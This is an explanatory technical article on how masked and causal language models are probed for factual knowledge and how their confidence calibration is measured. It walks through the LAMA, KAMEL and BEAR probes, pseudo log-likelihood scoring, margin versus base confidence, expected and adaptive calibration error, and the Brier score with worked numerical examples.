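# Calibration of masked and causal language models on factual knowledge: how overconfidence arises and how it is measured

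## What does it mean for a language model to be confident about a fact?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on large collections of writing, and its parameters come to store much factual knowledge, so a model given the words "The capital of Uganda is" will often continue with "Kampala". The same calculation also produces a number for how strongly the model favours that answer. Calibration is how closely such numbers match how often the answers are right. If a model gives a thousand answers at a confidence of 0.8, about 800 of them should be right. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) ran this test on a range of models and found most of them overconfident, meaning that their confidence was higher than their accuracy. Models that learn by filling in hidden words did worst. It is less clear how much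 of the overconfidence comes from the models and how much from the way researchers compute the confidence score.

### Two ways of learning to predict words

Models work on tokens, pieces of text drawn from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer name may fall into several. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *BEAR*, give the example of "Togo": one version of the model BERT cuts it into "To" and "go", and another version, which ignores capital letters, keeps it whole. For any position in a sentence the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary (about 30,000 of them in BERT's case). A function called the softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. That is the probability distribution over tokens. After "The capital of Uganda is" it might put 0.6 on "Kampala", 0.1 on "the", 0.05 on "a" and spread the rest thinly over everything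 else. (These figures are invented, and they pretend that "Kampala" is a single token.)

Causal models, such as GPT-2 and Llama, learn to predict each token from the ones before it. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, set out the training objective, which amounts to making this sum as small as possible over all the training text:

$$-\sum_{i} \log \Pr(x_{i+1} \mid x_0, \dots, x_i)$$

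Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$. In the sentence "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", the model predicts "capital" from "The", then "of" from "The capital", and so on, until it predicts "Kampala" from the five words before it. The penalty at each step is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the model gave "Kampala" a probability of 0.6, the penalty is about 0.5. If it gave 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6.

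Masked models do a different exercise, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, made popular. The training procedure hides some of the tokens, and the model has to restore them from the text on both sides. Given "The ... of Uganda is ...", it should put high probability on "capital" in one gap and on "Kampala" in the other. The sum now runs only over the set $A$ of hidden positions, and each prediction depends on the damaged sentence $\bar{x}$:

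$$-\sum_{i \in A} \log \Pr(x_i \mid \bar{x})$$

A masked model is also trained to fill gaps such as "The ... of Uganda is Kampala" using the words after the gap, which a causal model never sees when it predicts a token. However, Xiao and Zhu point out that a masked model predicts each hidden token independently of the other hidden tokens, even when they clearly depend on each other. A causal model's token probabilities can be multiplied to give the probability of the whole sentence, but a masked model's cannot, so scoring a sentence with BERT requires a substitute for that probability.

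The models that write text today are causal. Masked training is now used mainly in encoders, which turn text into numbers for another program, such as a classifier. Even there, the two kinds of training are starting to be combined. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) found that encoders trained causally and then with masking did better than those trained with masking alone.

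### From the probability of a word to confidence in a fact

A relational fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Uganda, has-capital, Kampala). Public databases such as Wikidata store facts in this form. A template such as "The capital of [X] is [Y]" turns a fact into a sentence by putting the subject in [X] and the object in [Y]. Accuracy is the share of facts for which the model's top answer is correct.

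The probability of the token "Kampala" is an imperfect measure of the model's confidence in the fact, because it also depends on how else the sentence might continue. In the invented distribution above, the 0.1 on "the" and the 0.05 on "a" reflect other possible wordings rather than doubt about Ugandan geography. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) includes a real example among its sample outputs. The larger BERT model completed "English bulldog is a subclass of" with "dogs" at a probability of about 0.74, and gave only 0.09 to "dog", the answer in the key. Exact-match scoring would count this as a confident error, even though the model classified the bulldog correctly.

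One way around this is to use a closed answer set, a fixed list of candidates that includes one correct answer and whose probabilities sum to one. In the simplest version, confidence is the probability of the most likely candidate. This confidence is conditional, since it measures how much probability the model assigns to Kampala relative to the other cities on the list, assuming that one of them is Uganda's capital.

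A model's accuracy does not determine its calibration. Suppose models A and B each name the capitals of 100 countries. Model A gets 80 right but gives every answer a confidence of 0.99, so it is badly calibrated, with confidence 19 percentage points too high. Model B gets only 20 right but gives every answer a confidence of 0.2, so it is perfectly calibrated, and a user can tell from the low scores that its answers need checking. Neither model's scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because each model gives all its answers the same score. The ability to distinguish them is called discrimination. Model B could have it with the same accuracy and calibration if it gave ten answers a confidence of 0.9 and got nine right, and gave the other ninety about 0.12 and got eleven right.

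Petroni and colleagues reported that BERT's high-confidence predictions were often correct, and they found a strong correlation between the log probability of the model's first choice and whether that choice was right. This property, called discrimination, is useful but compatible with any amount of overconfidence. A model that is right 60% of the time when it assigns a probability of 0.99, and 30% of the time when it assigns 0.9, would still discriminate between right and wrong answers.

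Calibration is also a property of many answers taken together, so a single confident mistake proves little. If a model is well calibrated, one in twenty of the answers it gives with 0.95 confidence should be wrong. Wiland and colleagues print a random selection of errors by Llama 2 13B, a causal model with 13 billion parameters, and the errors are of mixed kinds. The model assigned 0.79 to the University of Washington as the place where Gary Trent Jr. studied, and 0.08 to the correct answer, Duke. It assigned 0.60 to Turkey as the place where the Turkish Olympic medallist Kazım Ayvaz died, a sensible guess, and 0.01 to Sweden, where he did die. The most confident of these errors, at 0.95, was "Ronaldo represents Portugal", but the Wikidata entry meant the Brazilian Ronaldo, so the question is at least as much at fault as the model.

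(A note on words: Dong, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Factual Knowledge in Pretrained Language Models*, use "calibrating" for correcting false facts stored in a model, which is a different matter.)

### How researchers have probed models for facts

Measuring calibration requires a large set of facts and a fair way of asking for them. Petroni and colleagues released the first widely used set, LAMA, in 2019. They said a model knows a fact if it can predict the missing object in a sentence that expresses the fact. They wrote one template per relation by hand and had each model rank the roughly 21,000 tokens that all the models' vocabularies shared. Later work mostly used the part of LAMA drawn from Wikidata, which covers 41 relations with up to 1,000 facts each. On that part, the larger BERT model ranked the right token first 32.3% of the time overall and 74.5% of the time on one-to-one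 relations, such as that between a country and its capital.

LAMA covered left-to-right models such as Transformer-XL, which scored 18.3%, as well as masked models, although later papers often describe it as a test for masked models only. Its format does favour masked models. In "Patrick Oboya plays in ... position", the word after the gap is a strong hint, and a left-to-right model has to answer before reaching it.

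LAMA had three faults that matter for calibration:

- **Single-token answers.** Petroni and colleagues excluded longer answers because generating them requires extra settings, such as how to correct for length, which would blur the measurement. The cost is high. Wiland and colleagues found that the tokenizer of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, splits 88% of the names of 194 UN member countries.
- **Several correct answers.** For "Germany shares a border with ..." LAMA expects "Poland" and marks "Denmark" wrong. In a calibration study, every such case makes a model look more overconfident than it is.
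- **Skewed answers.** In the relation that links a place to its continent, 72% of the facts have the answer "Antarctica", because Wikidata lists a great many small islands there. A model that always produced "Antarctica" would score 72%.

*KAMEL* (Kalo and Fichtel, 2022) dealt with the first two by letting causal models write out their answers. The prompt contains up to ten worked examples in a fixed format, followed by a question, such as which languages Natalie Portman speaks. Answers can be any length, a question can have up to ten correct answers, and alternative names such as "USA" count. If the expected list is English, Spanish, Hebrew, Japanese and French, and the model writes English, Spanish, French and Italian, three of its four answers are correct (75% precision) and it has found three of the five expected languages (60% recall).

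The change made the test much harder. OPT-13B, a causal model, reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 52.9% on LAMA but only 24.0% on the same relations in KAMEL. The answers were still skewed. The model scored highest, 93%, on animal breed, because most of the animals in the data are racehorses and all of those are Thoroughbreds. The skew toward Antarctica also reappeared. And because the method requires models to generate free text, it can't be used to test masked models.

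BEAR, which Wiland and colleagues published in 2024, drops both gap-filling and free writing. It puts each candidate into the template and has the model score the complete statements. In their illustration the four scores are:

| Statement | Score |
|---|---|
| The capital of Uganda is Kampala. | −6.2 |
| The capital of Uganda is Bandar Seri Begawan. | −7.1 |
| The capital of Uganda is Thimphu. | −8.4 |
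| The capital of Uganda is Buenos Aires. | −9.8 |

The scores are logarithms of probabilities, and the model's answer is Kampala, the candidate whose score is closest to zero. A causal model produces such a score directly. For a masked model, researchers compute a substitute by hiding the tokens one at a time and adding up the results. Both methods allow candidates with any number of tokens, and both kinds of model can be tested on the same question with the same options.

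Ranking also keeps a model's expectations about phrasing from being mistaken for ignorance. In *LM-PUB-QUIZ*, Ploner, Wiland and colleagues (2025) continued training a BERT model on scientific abstracts and tested its factual knowledge as it trained. The retrained model's top three words for filling the gap in "The native language of Marie Curie is ..." were "considered", "discussed" and "presented". Its factual knowledge appeared to have collapsed when measured by gap-filling, but the drop was much smaller when the model only had to rank suitable candidates.

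| Probe | Method | Kinds of model | Longer answers | Several correct answers | Distribution of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA (2019) | Fill one gap | Mainly masked | No | Counts one, marks the rest wrong | Skewed |
| KAMEL (2022) | Write the answer | Causal | Yes | Accepts up to ten | Skewed |
| BEAR (2024) | Rank whole statements | Both | Yes | Picks facts with one answer | Balanced within each relation |

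### The BEAR data

BEAR contains 7,731 facts from 60 relations. Wiland and colleagues started with KAMEL's 234 relations and removed two-thirds, including those whose facts change too fast (where a person lives) or whose Wikidata entries tend to be incomplete (what a thing is made of). They also removed subjects whose names reveal the answer, such as "Apple Watch" in a question about its manufacturer, and kept only entities with at least 10,000 Wikipedia page views. Within each relation, every answer is correct equally often, so a model gains nothing by favouring a common one.

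The number of options differs by relation. Fourteen relations are one-to-one, with 60 facts and 60 options each. In the other 46, several subjects share an answer, and a question has between 5 and 25 options, about 23 on average. Kissling and colleagues mistakenly give this average as 6.5, which is the number of facts per answer in Wiland and colleagues' description. With 6.5 options, blind guessing would score around 15% on these relations, but it scores 5.1%. The error matters because the number of options affects how well calibrated a model appears.

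BEAR is designed so that each question has only one correct answer, and the data come close to meeting this goal. Wiland and colleagues checked 100 random facts from a larger variant of BEAR, which has 40,916 facts, and found that about 11% had more than one correct answer among the options, compared with 35% for LAMA's Wikidata facts. They expect the smaller set to be cleaner, but some of the overconfidence measured on it will still come from correct answers missing from the answer key.

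Accuracy on BEAR ranges from 11.4% for a small multilingual masked model to 66.9% for Llama 2 13B. At similar sizes, the masked models are slightly more accurate than the causal ones. The smaller BERT, with 109 million parameters, scores 18.4%, while the smallest GPT-2, with 137 million, scores 13.5%. So if BERT's confidence turns out to be less reliable than GPT-2's, lower accuracy does not explain the difference.

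## How is a confidence score computed for each kind of model?

Kissling and colleagues take the ranking that BEAR produces and turn it into a probability. For a fact such as (Uganda, has-capital, Kampala), the procedure has four steps:

1. Put the subject and each candidate answer into the template.
2. Have the model score every statement.
3. Apply a softmax to the scores.
4. Take the candidate with the largest number as the model's answer, and the number itself as the confidence.

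The method for causal and masked models differs only in the scoring step, which also takes the most compute. With one template per relation, evaluating the smallest GPT-2 on BEAR requires computing 2.6 million token scores.

### Scoring a statement with a causal model

The score for a causal model is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole statement. By the chain rule, that probability is the product of the token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

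$$\log P(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|x|} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $|x|$ is the number of tokens in the statement $x$, and $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. One pass through the model gives every term.

### Scoring a statement with a masked model

The substitute for masked models is the pseudo log-likelihood. The program hides each token in turn and adds up the log probabilities that the model gives to the missing tokens:

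$$\mathrm{PLL}(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|x|} \log P(x_t \mid x_{\setminus t})$$

The symbol $x_{\setminus t}$ means the statement with token $t$ hidden. Each term uses a copy of the statement with a different token hidden, so a statement of seven tokens takes seven passes.

The sum is not the logarithm of the statement's probability, because it counts the link between two words twice, once when predicting each word. In a language with only two sentences, "Kampala Uganda" and "Thimphu Bhutan", each written half the time, the true probability of either is 0.5. A perfect masked model that sees one word can predict the other with certainty, so every term in the sum is log 1, or zero, and the score corresponds to a probability of 1 for each sentence. This double counting may be one reason why masked models are measured as more overconfident than causal ones.

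*Masked Language Model Scoring* (Salazar, Liang and colleagues, 2019) used RoBERTa's pseudo log-likelihoods to help pick the best of 100 transcripts that a speech recogniser proposed for each recording. This cut the word error rate on clean recordings from 7.26% to 5.05%. The researchers multiplied the score by a weight tuned on separate data before adding it to the recogniser's own score, and they noted that it did not have to be a true probability. The scale of the scores matters more for calibration, because the softmax depends on how far apart they are, and the confidence procedure described earlier has no tuned weight to set that scale.

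Names cause a further problem, because tokenizers often split them into pieces. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, give the example of "souvenir", which BERT's tokenizer splits into "so", "##uven" and "##ir" (the hash marks show that a piece continues a word). When the program hides only "so", the model still has "##uven" and "##ir" as input, and hardly anything else fits in front of them. The other pieces are about as easy to predict, so a rare word gets a far higher score than it should.

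Their correction is to hide the piece that the model has to predict along with all later pieces of the same word. The model predicts "so" while it sees none of the word, then "##uven" while it sees "so", then "##ir" while it sees both:

$$\mathrm{PLL}_{\text{l2r}}(x) = \sum_{w} \sum_{t=1}^{|w|} \log P\left(x_{w,t} \mid x_{\setminus (w,\, t' \ge t)}\right)$$

Here $x_{w,t}$ is piece $t$ of word $w$, and $|w|$ is the number of pieces in that word. Each piece is conditioned on the statement without that piece and the later pieces of the same word, so the chain rule applies again within each word.

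Kauf and Ivanova tested the correction on short sentences such as "The traveler lost the souvenir". The original score tended to rise with the number of tokens, although longer sentences should on average be less probable. The corrected score fell with length and agreed much better with GPT-2's log-likelihoods. Hiding every piece of the word each time also helped, but it seemed to penalise split words too heavily. On a large grammar test, where a model must prefer a correct sentence to a faulty one, the correction raised the accuracy of four masked models by only 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points. The correction should matter more for a probe like BEAR, whose answers are mostly names.

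Wiland and colleagues built the correction into BEAR. Kissling and colleagues write that they use it too, but they print the original formula. The correction applies only within a word. "Bandar Seri Begawan" is three words, so the model still has "Seri Begawan" as context when it predicts "Bandar". Names of several words therefore keep some of the advantage that the correction removes from single words.

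### From scores to confidence

Write $\ell_i$ for the score of candidate $i$ and $K$ for the number of candidates. The softmax gives each candidate the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\ell_j}}$$

Base confidence is the largest of these probabilities. Margin confidence is the largest minus the second largest:

$$C_{\text{Base}} = p_{[1]} \qquad\qquad C_{\text{Margin}} = p_{[1]} - p_{[2]}$$

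Here are the steps for the four capitals in the illustration by Wiland and colleagues:

| Candidate | Score $\ell$ | $e^{\ell}$ | Probability after softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kampala | −6.2 | 0.00203 | 0.65 |
| Bandar Seri Begawan | −7.1 | 0.00083 | 0.26 |
| Thimphu | −8.4 | 0.00022 | 0.07 |
| Buenos Aires | −9.8 | 0.00006 | 0.02 |

Base confidence is 0.65 and margin confidence is 0.38 (0.647 minus 0.263).

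If the scores come from a causal model, the third column holds the probabilities the model assigns to the four statements. These sum to about 0.3%, and the softmax rescales them to sum to 100%. Only the differences between scores affect the result. Lowering every score by ten would make each statement about 22,000 times less probable but leave base confidence at 0.65.

For a causal model, the 0.65 is the probability that a text is the Kampala statement, given that it is one of these four. Ploner and colleagues read such values as the probability that a statement is correct, given that at least one of the answers is. This reading infers what is true from what people are likely to write, which is not always safe. When they averaged the softmax probabilities over all the places in BEAR's continent relation, RoBERTa's averages were skewed toward South America and Antarctica and GPT-2's toward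 Europe, although every continent is the right answer equally often. Some of the probability on an answer can thus come from a general bias toward that answer, whatever the subject.

Yoshikawa and Okazaki (2023), in *Selective-LAMA*, tried to correct the confidence of masked models for their leaning toward certain answers regardless of the subject. From the probability of the model's answer, they subtracted the probability it gave the same answer when the subject was also hidden, as in "... was born in ...". On the Wikidata facts in LAMA, the corrected score separated right answers from wrong ones better than the plain probability for RoBERTa, but not for the smaller BERT.

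### Why margin confidence is not a probability of being right

Margin confidence is a natural measure of doubt because it is low whenever the top two candidates are close. It can also reach zero, whereas base confidence can never fall below 0.25 when there are four candidates.

If base confidence were perfectly calibrated, 65% of answers with a base confidence of 0.65 would be right. An answer like Kampala would get a margin confidence of 0.38, which is too low by 0.26, the probability of the runner-up. If two candidates had a probability of 0.5 each, the margin would be zero, even though either answer would be right half the time.

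Let $b$ be average base confidence minus accuracy, and let $r$ be the average probability of the runner-up. Switching to margin confidence changes the overall gap from $b$ to $b - r$. The new gap is smaller in size only if $b$ is more than half of $r$, so the switch helps only if base confidence was too high to begin with. Kissling and colleagues found that it lowered the calibration error (roughly, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of all sixteen models in their main comparison on BEAR, and they recommend the margin as a way to reduce overconfidence. Their result is good evidence that base confidence was too high, but weaker evidence that the margin contains better information, since subtracting almost any suitable amount would have helped.

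The switch can also make calibration worse. On another test, with four options per question, it raised the calibration error of Qwen3.5-9B, a causal model tuned to follow instructions, from 0.28 to 0.54. The margin is never larger than base confidence, so an increase this large means that base confidence was already too low.

The margin also does little to lower confidence in the most extreme mistakes. If a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.99, at most 0.01 is left for the runner-up, so the margin is at least 0.98. Yoshikawa and Okazaki make a similar point about a related score, the difference between the log probabilities of the top two tokens, which has no upper limit and so can't be compared directly with accuracy. They could still use it to decide which questions a model should leave unanswered, because that depends only on the order of the scores.

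### Adding or averaging the token scores

Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens produces the wrong answer in the Uganda example. The division is meant to help long names, which the sum seems to put at a disadvantage because every additional token can only lower it. If each word and the full stop count as one token, the Kampala statement has seven tokens and an average score of −0.89, while the Bandar Seri Begawan statement has nine tokens and an average of −0.79. A softmax over the averages then gives Bandar Seri Begawan, the capital of Brunei, the highest score at 0.31, and Kampala 0.28.

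Wiland and colleagues use "souvenir" again to illustrate the problem with averaging. Given "so" and "##uven", a causal model assigns the final "##ir" a probability close to one, so its log-probability is close to zero and raises the word's average. "Gift" is a single token, so its score isn't raised in this way. In their tests, averaging tended to lower accuracy.

Averaging also narrows the range of confidence, because it divides the score differences between statements by seven or more before the softmax is applied. Kissling and colleagues compared the sum and the average, each computed over the whole statement and over the answer alone. Both averages gave lower calibration errors than both sums, but significantly lower accuracy. With averages over the whole statement, the confidence of opt-1.3b, a causal model with 1.3 billion parameters, never exceeded 0.5.

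They rightly regard part of the improvement in calibration as artificial. If averaging pushes all the confidences of a model with 15% accuracy down to around 0.15, the model will look well calibrated but have almost no discrimination. Averaging made calibration worse for accurate models, because their confidence stayed low even when their answers were right. On the four-option test, averaging left confidence split almost evenly among the options.

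Kissling and colleagues settled on the sum over the whole statement because it did best on a combined measure, the harmonic mean of accuracy and one minus the calibration error:

$$H = \frac{2 \cdot \text{ACC} \cdot (1 - \text{ACE})}{\text{ACC} + (1 - \text{ACE})}$$

ACC is accuracy and ACE is their version of calibration error. They describe the harmonic mean $H$ as weighting the two equally, but a harmonic mean responds mostly to the smaller of its two parts. For opt-1.3b, which has an accuracy of 0.31 and a calibration error of 0.21 under the summed score, a gain of one percentage point in accuracy raises $H$ more than six times as much as an equal reduction in calibration error. The measure therefore favoured the most accurate method.

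A better argument for the sum, at least for causal models, is that a softmax over summed scores gives exactly the model's probability for each statement, given that the text is one of the candidates. A softmax over averages doesn't give a probability that the model assigns to anything. If a causal model is overconfident with summed scores, the cause is therefore its probabilities or the decision to treat them as probabilities of truth, not how the scores were combined. For masked models, neither method is guaranteed to give the model's probability for a statement.

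### Scoring the whole statement or only the answer

For a causal model and a template that ends with the answer, this choice makes little difference. The tokens in "The capital of Uganda is" have the same probabilities whichever city follows, so these probabilities cancel out in the softmax. Only the full stop after the answer can still make a small difference.

Whether a causal model's score covers only the answer or the whole statement matters a great deal when the answer comes first, as in "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." The score of the answer alone would be the probability that a text begins with "Kampala", which doesn't depend on the country. The score of the whole statement also includes the probability of "Uganda" after "Kampala is the capital of".

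In a masked model, changing the candidate answer can change every token's score, because the answer is part of the input when the model predicts the other words. Scoring only the answer would save most of the passes, and for a one-token answer the score is the probability the model assigns to it at the gap, as in LAMA. But Wiland and colleagues found that scoring only the answer made the models significantly less accurate.

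### Confidence without a list of answers

Users rarely give a model a list of answers to choose from. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, measured confidence without such a list, defining it differently for each kind of model.

For masked models, confidence is the highest probability the model assigns to any token in the vocabulary at the masked position. Yoshikawa and Okazaki use the logarithm of this probability and give examples from the smaller BERT. The model assigned about 0.999 to Colombo as the capital of Sri Lanka, and 0.61 to Latin as the language of Adrianus Valerius, where the answer key has Dutch.

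A causal model can write answers of any length, so Zhao and colleagues estimate its confidence by sampling. The model first writes a main answer by choosing the most probable token at each step. It then answers the same prompt 100 more times, drawing each token at random according to its probability. Confidence is the share of the 100 samples that match the main answer. To compare answers, a program reduces words to their basic forms and accepts two answers if one contains the other, so "guitars" matches "a guitar". Because sampling takes a lot of computation, Zhao and colleagues did this for only 10,000 prompts.

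Zhao and colleagues treat the two definitions of confidence as comparable, but sampling pools different wordings of an answer and the probability at the gap does not. If a masked model assigns 0.45 to "guitar" and 0.25 to "guitars", its confidence is 0.45. A causal model with the same probabilities would write one or the other in about 70 of 100 samples, so its confidence would be 0.70. This difference alone would make causal models look more confident than masked ones. Pooling therefore cannot explain why Zhao and colleagues found BERT overconfident and Llama 3 8B underconfident.

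However, answer length may play a part. In a separate analysis, they measured Llama 3 8B's confidence as the probability of its whole written answer. This confidence was 0.10 below accuracy for one-token answers and 0.06 above it for five-token answers.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) uses a simpler form of sampling on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The model answers each question 100 times, and its confidence is the share of the most common answer. The samples use a temperature of 1. Temperature divides the token scores before the softmax, so a value of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature would raise the confidence by making answers repeat more often, without changing what the model has learned. The share also varies by chance. If an answer has a true probability of 0.5, its share in 100 samples will typically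 be off by about 0.05.

Sampling needs only the written answers, so researchers can use it on models whose developers do not release token probabilities and on models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. It also works with fixed options. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) applies it to multiple-choice questions, with invalid replies as a separate category, and describes the result as a measure of answer stability. This is accurate because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a confidence of 1.

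## What do expected calibration error and the Brier score measure?

A calibration test needs only the model's confidence in each answer and whether the answer was right. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at a confidence of 0.9, of which 30 are right, and another 50 at 0.6, of which 20 are right. Its accuracy is 50% and its average confidence is 75%, so it is overconfident.

### From a diagram to a single number

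A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. A researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence and plots one point per bin, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. The points of a perfectly calibrated model lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The invented test gives two points, (0.9, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), both below the diagonal. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) traces these diagrams to tables that meteorologists made around 1920.

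A good diagram also shows how many answers each point represents, since a large gap at a confidence the model almost never gives does little harm. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) lists leaving this out as a common mistake.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, with each bin counting in proportion to its size:

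$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

$M$ is the number of bins, $n_m$ the number of answers in bin $m$, $N$ the total number of answers, and $\text{acc}_m$ and $\text{conf}_m$ the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. In the invented test, the gaps between accuracy and average confidence are 0.3 and 0.2, and each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.25.

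The bins usually have equal width. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, describe 15 equal-width bins as the most popular choice. Confidences tend to cluster, though, so a few of these bins may hold nearly all the answers. Adaptive calibration error (ACE) moves the bin edges so that every bin holds the same number of answers. With $R$ such bins, it is a plain average:

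$$\text{ACE} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\left|\text{acc}_r - \text{conf}_r\right|$$

Kissling and colleagues use this version, with 20 bins. It differs from the ACE that Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*. The original computes the error separately for each possible answer, including those the model did not choose, and then averages the results. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) calls the version that uses only the model's top answer "aECE", which avoids confusion. Values from the two versions are not comparable. The original would also be hard to use on BEAR, where each answer is correct for only a handful of facts.

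ECE and ACE both discard the direction of the error, because they take absolute values. Kissling and colleagues read the direction off their calibration curves, which are reliability diagrams under another name. A signed error gives it as a number. Dropping the absolute value and subtracting accuracy from confidence gives

$$\text{signed error} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\left(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\right) = \text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

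In the invented test, the signed error is 0.75 − 0.50 = +0.25, where the plus sign means overconfidence. The bins cancel out of the formula, so the choice of bins does not affect the signed error. However, overconfidence in some bins can offset underconfidence in others. If a model is right 70% of the time at a confidence of 0.9 and 50% of the time at 0.3, and uses the two equally often, its signed error is zero but its ECE is 0.2. ECE is never smaller than the absolute value of the signed error, and the two are equal, as in the invented test, only when no two bins have errors in opposite directions.

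### The Brier score

Glenn Brier proposed his score for weather forecasts in 1950. Applied to right-or-wrong labels, it is the average squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. For the invented test:

| Confidence | Outcome | Answers | Squared difference | Total |
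|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Right | 30 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | Wrong | 20 | 0.81 | 16.2 |
| 0.6 | Right | 20 | 0.16 | 3.2 |
| 0.6 | Wrong | 30 | 0.36 | 10.8 |

The totals add up to 30.5, so the score is 0.305. More than half of it comes from the 20 errors at a confidence of 0.9.

The squaring gives the score a useful property. Suppose an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right and the model gives it confidence $c$. The expected penalty is

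$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second term does not depend on the confidence, and the first is smallest when $c = q$. A model therefore can't improve its expected score by giving a confidence other than the true chance. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

A second kind of Brier score adds up the squared differences between probability and target for all $K$ candidates, where the target is 1 for the correct one and 0 for the rest. In the earlier example with four capitals, the probabilities were about 0.65 for Kampala, 0.26 for Bandar Seri Begawan, 0.07 for Thimphu and 0.02 for Buenos Aires. Kampala is correct, so the right-or-wrong score is about 0.12, and the score over all options is about 0.20.

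The two scores differ more when the model is wrong. If the same probabilities came from a question about Brunei, whose capital is Bandar Seri Begawan, the right-or-wrong score would be 0.42 and the all-options score 0.97. If the question were about Argentina, the right-or-wrong score would still be 0.42, but the all-options score would be 1.46 because the model gave Buenos Aires almost no probability. When the model chooses a wrong answer, only the all-options score depends on how much probability it gave the correct one.

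Chidambaram and Ge consider it a pitfall to use the right-or-wrong version of the Brier score as the overall measure of a model's predictions. They prove that a model can be wrong every time and still score close to zero. For example, with 60 options, as in BEAR's one-to-one relations, a model could spread its probability almost evenly and always put slightly more than 1/60 on a wrong answer. Its right-or-wrong score would be about 0.0003 and its ECE about 0.02, while its all-options score would be about 0.98. Chidambaram and Ge give a 2023 study of stated confidence by Tian and colleagues as an example of the pitfall. Kissling and colleagues cite that study as a precedent for their choice of labels.

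The objection is fair if the Brier score is meant to measure how much a model knows. It is weaker if accuracy is reported too, as in Kissling and colleagues' paper, and the Brier score is used only to assess confidence in the chosen answer. When a model is always wrong, a confidence of 0.017 is useful because it indicates that the answers are unreliable. The right-or-wrong version is also the only one that works with margin confidence, which provides no probabilities for the other answers. Kissling and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that a fuller assessment would cover all the options.

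### What goes into a Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. If $g$ runs over the groups of answers that share a confidence, and $a$ is the overall accuracy, then

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}(\text{conf}_g - \text{acc}_g)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \; - \; \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}(\text{acc}_g - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \; + \; \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

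Reliability is a squared calibration error, so despite its name a high value is bad. Resolution is high when accuracy differs greatly between groups, so it reflects discrimination. Uncertainty depends only on the accuracy. For the invented test, the parts are:

- reliability: 0.5 × 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.065
- resolution: 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.5)² + 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.5)² = 0.01
- uncertainty: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

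The score is 0.065 − 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.305, as before. Most of it is uncertainty, which no change to the confidences can remove. (The split is exact only when all answers in a group have the same confidence. With wider bins, small extra terms appear.)

Suppose a researcher replaces the model's confidences with 0.5 for all 100 answers. The ECE falls from 0.25 to 0, because half the answers are right, and the Brier score improves from 0.305 to 0.25. Yet the new confidences have no discrimination, whereas the original ones were higher for the group with more right answers. If the researcher instead keeps the two groups and corrects their confidences to 0.6 and 0.4, the ECE is also 0, and the Brier score is 0.24, only 0.01 better than with the constant confidence.

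Using a constant confidence can also produce a low ECE on real data. Chidambaram and Ge took an image classifier with 85% accuracy, measured its accuracy on 10,000 images, and used that accuracy as its confidence for each of 40,000 other images. The ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the model's scores by a fitted number before the softmax, reduced it only to 0.026. But the constant worsened the all-options Brier score from 0.227 to 0.275, while temperature scaling improved it to 0.220. They point out that early studies of language models' calibration in question answering reported only accuracy and ECE, which would not have revealed that a model's confidence was constant.

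*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that very high accuracy has a similar effect. A model that is right 95% of the time and always has a confidence of 1 has an ECE of only 0.05, even though its confidence is no lower when it is wrong.

### The fair baseline

A Brier score means little without something to compare it with. Kissling and colleagues mark 0.25 as the random baseline, the score for always giving a confidence of 0.5. But a confidence of 0.5 is a poor guess for a model that is usually wrong. The best constant is the model's own accuracy, and it scores exactly the uncertainty term:

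$$\text{BS}_{\text{baseline}} = a(1-a)$$

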